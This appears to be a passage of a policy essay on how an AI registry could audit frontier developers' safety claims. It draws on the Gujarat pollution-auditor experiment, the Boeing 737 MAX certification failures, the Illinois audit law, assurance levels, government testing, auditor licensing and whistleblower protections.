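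The Commission tried to add revocation and expiry dates to REACH once the registry was running, and gave up after more than five years. An AI registry that started with disclosure alone could likewise fail to add consequences later. Bailey's side could answer that the failed revision also shows how hard it is to repair a detailed law that turns out to be wrong. Lawmakers could reduce both risks by writing the default consequence into the law and letting the regulator update the list of tests, as the Commission can still amend REACH's annexes.

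## Who does the auditing and who pays

Regulators rarely have enough staff to judge all the evidence registrants submit, so many laws rely on private auditors. The audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from an experiment with factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

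Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reporting, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

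Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
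- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did.

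| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

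The plants also became cleaner. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network, reports that air and water pollution fell by 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator usually threatened to close plants or cut off their power when they exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but seldom did so for small violations.

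Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they could not measure each part's effect separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an unchecked auditor can simply keep the extra money. They also warn that the effects could fade after two years, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

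Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, the plants pay a fixed price, and software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence the choice.

### A market with few auditors and few clients

The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms available in its first year. An AI registry might have ten large developers and only a few organisations that can test a frontier model, so some parts of the system would work less well.

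Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, since a registry could collect the money by invoicing ten companies. Random assignment is harder, because an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. A registry could draw auditors at random every three years, after excluding those with ties to the developer or its competitors. If there are only four or five auditors, those exclusions might leave few to draw from.

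Having few auditors could also make each one more careful of its reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reports reliable without oversight. They cite research on credit ratings, a market dominated by a few agencies. The research compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

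Repeat checks give less information when there are few audits. Suppose one firm audits three developers and examines 22 claims from each, as in the sampling plan described earlier. Suppose also that 5% of the claims are false, the firm approves all 66, and a second team notices half the false claims it examines. Rechecking 20% of the firm's work would then catch at least one false claim only about 28% of the time. Rechecking all 66 claims would raise this to about 81%. A registry should therefore recheck a much larger share than Gujarat did, starting with the claims that could do the most harm if false.

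An accuracy bonus for auditors works better for claims that can be checked by counting than for claims that require judgment. Two honest auditors who count the correct answers in the same log should get the same total, so a registry can pay a bonus to an auditor whose total matches a second team's recount. But auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a safeguard is strong enough, and a bonus for agreement would then reward the first auditor for guessing what the second team will think.

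### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation law allows a much less independent arrangement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise a manufacturer's own employees to certify parts of an aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing employed about 1,500 of these representatives, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had first designed MCAS to work only at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff responsible for pilot training about this change.

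Ten aviation authorities and NASA concluded in a 2019 review that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. They also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of such employees who responded said they had perceived such pressure.

Delegation has advantages, because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could never match their numbers. Commercial flying had become extremely safe under this system. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each representative. It also set penalties for managers who interfere with the representatives' work.

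A registry could let a developer's internal auditors check routine claims, but it would need enough expert staff of its own to question them. It would also need developers to report changes made after an audit. If a developer makes a model stronger without telling the auditor, everyone will be relying on a description of a weaker model.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first count as large, whichever is later. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement but dropped it during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

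The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk and the ban on false statements. Incident reports come under section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check directly whether the developer filed them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary, describes an audit of compliance with the whole act, which is broader than the text requires.

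In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

This audit mainly checks whether the developer does what it promised, not whether each capability claim is true. Suppose the developer in the virology example promises in its framework to test every model for biological risk and to have a senior manager approve the results. If the auditor finds that the test took place and the manager signed, the developer has kept this promise, even if the model scored 41% rather than the reported 24%.

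The ban on false statements gives a thorough auditor a reason to trace a virology score to its records, because a seriously wrong score could be a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, which would violate section 10. But the act doesn't require auditors to trace or repeat any particular test. A registry could fix this by specifying which claims every auditor must check.

Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the results. But the developer still chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Duflo and colleagues found widespread false reporting under the same basic arrangement in Gujarat. Gujarat also required plants to change auditors after three years, a safeguard Illinois lacks.

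The Illinois act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Developers can require auditors to read sensitive material on site and forbid them to copy it or take notes. The act doesn't expressly entitle auditors to run the model or interview staff. An auditor could argue that it needs to do both, but it would have to make that argument to the developer, which is its client.

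Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer keeps the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. If either office asks for access, the act again provides for a redacted version.

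The attorney general might still obtain the full report during an investigation or lawsuit. Legislators seem to have anticipated this, because they exempted unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests. But officials may need the redacted pages to decide whether an investigation is worthwhile. An AI registry should have a clear right to read the whole report, if necessary at the developer's offices.

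Industry groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the audit requirement as premature, because there were no certified auditors or settled methods. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. NYU Stern considers the objection weak, since everyone has until 2028 to prepare and the act will create demand for auditors. That demand may produce more auditors, but not necessarily good ones. The act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for AI safety yet. It also sets a fine for a developer that skips the audit, but no penalty for an auditor who does it badly.

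NYU Stern is more worried about vague frameworks. No auditor can show that a company broke a promise that it "may also solicit external expert input". Annual audits, like heavier fines, give developers another reason to write vague commitments.

### Levels of assurance

"Audited" can mean that someone spent three weeks with a model or that a team monitored the company for years. Brundage and colleagues define their four levels of assurance partly by how much the auditor can see. The table applies each level to the virology claim.

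| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could do about the 24% score | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Ask the model its own virology questions, but mostly trust the developer's account of the original test | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Also samples of test logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Repeat the original test and confirm that customers use the same model | $1 million or more |
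| 3, high | Several years | Also the weights, detailed records of computer use, and any process or decision | Look for test runs the developer didn't report | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, and buildings at short notice | Rule out forged logs and hidden runs, even if the developer is trying to deceive | Several million dollars a year |

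Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In their January 2026 paper, they expected the second level to become practical by mid-2026.

A registry needs at least the second level to confirm a developer's own score, and even then auditors could miss a determined fraud. The cost looks affordable for the companies that the American laws cover. A $1 million audit would cost a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold 0.2% of its revenue, and the largest developers a far smaller share.

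Illinois does not specify a level of audit. Its auditors will see confidential documents and assess management, which goes beyond some of what the first level requires. But even a first-level auditor has to query a model, and Illinois auditors could complete their work without doing so.

Brundage and colleagues share the economists' concern about payment and want someone other than the audited company to pay for third-level audits. They called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to fund them. They also propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

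### Government testers

A government can also examine models itself. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of scientific experts. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

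Officials could therefore check the virology score by first asking for the full log and then putting the questions to the model themselves. They are in a much stronger position than the Illinois agency, which has no express power to test anything.

The office prefers to start with informal talks. This saves time if a provider cooperates, but a provider that expects months of talks has little reason to hurry. The office also has limited staff. The Commission reported more than 125 in 2025, many of whom worked on research and innovation policy, not enforcement. To add expertise, it offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for technical help with risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

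Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and tests some models before release, but developers give it that access voluntarily. Its American counterpart signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. A company may be more open with an institute that can't fine it. But the company can also stop cooperating when the results become inconvenient, so a registry should not rely on voluntary access to check its most important claims.

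New York pays for its new AI office by charging each large developer a pro rata share of the costs, and Illinois copied the arrangement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's version, the agency estimates its costs for the year, adds any earlier deficit and divides the total among the developers. The act doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on company size. The 12 auditors in the earlier sampling plan might each cost $250,000 a year including overheads, or $3 million in total. Split equally among ten developers, that would be $300,000 each, about the price of the cheapest first-level audit.

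These charges work like Gujarat's central fund, because a developer owes the same amount whatever the officials find. Illinois uses the money only to administer the act and leaves each developer to pay its own auditor. It could instead collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

California's new proposals include independent monitors for AI labs and emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The governor's 18 November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presents mandatory safety standards and oversight as the next step after the state's disclosure law. A year earlier, the advocacy group ARI had called for outside checks, arguing in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without them California may enforce its law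 only in fairly egregious cases.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published their Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify*, eight days before the governor's announcement. They defend the basic approach of California's law, under which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. Companies hold much of the expertise, and strict rules written too early could lock in bad methods. But the report concludes that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

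Skilled people are scarce, as the report's own contributors illustrate. One of its 13 writers has since joined the California office that receives developers' filings, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI. Such moves are legitimate and spread knowledge, but long waiting periods between jobs would exclude many of the few people who can do this work.

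### Licensed verification organisations

Some lawmakers want governments to license private auditors. Under the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft by two members of Congress that DLA Piper describes, the federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire to perform audits. A Virginia law, SB 384, requires state officials to study whether such a system would work. California is developing a framework to help businesses find outside assessors, which an expert quoted by CIO Dive calls a first step towards a system with more required audits. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

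Licensing would help a registry exclude incompetent auditors and punish dishonest ones, but the conflict of interest would remain because developers would still choose among the licensed firms. Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and the threat of losing their certificates didn't prevent false reports when nobody repeated the measurements. A licensing body would need to re-examine finished audits regularly and publish how often it found mistakes.

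Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. In a market with four auditors, however, revoking one accreditation would remove a quarter of the firms, so officials might hesitate to do it. Smaller penalties, such as withholding part of the fee, would be easier to use.

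### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about evidence that a developer has kept from its auditor. Illinois forbids developers to punish certain employees who tell the authorities, or suitable people inside the company, about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. California's law has similar protections, but DLA Piper notes that New York's does not.

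The Illinois protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who ran the virology test probably qualifies. A data-centre technician who noticed four unreported runs might not, although the state's general whistleblower law may protect them.

The act also doesn't list the outside auditor among the people an employee can safely report to. An engineer who told the auditor about the missing runs could have less protection than one who told the attorney general. Legislators should add auditors to the list, since the auditor is the person most likely to be asking about those runs.

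Whistleblowers can also expose a bad auditor. A junior member of the audit team may see a partner soften a finding to keep the client, much as IBT rewrote its conclusion about tumours after Monsanto objected. The Illinois protections apply only to AI developers, so an audit firm that dismissed the junior member for reporting this would not break the act, though it might break the general whistleblower law. A registry could require audit contracts to let every team member speak to the regulator directly.

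For their highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues propose paying people who reveal hidden computing power or theft. These rewards might attract some false accusations, but officials can check specific claims, such as a report of four missing test runs, against the developer's usage records.
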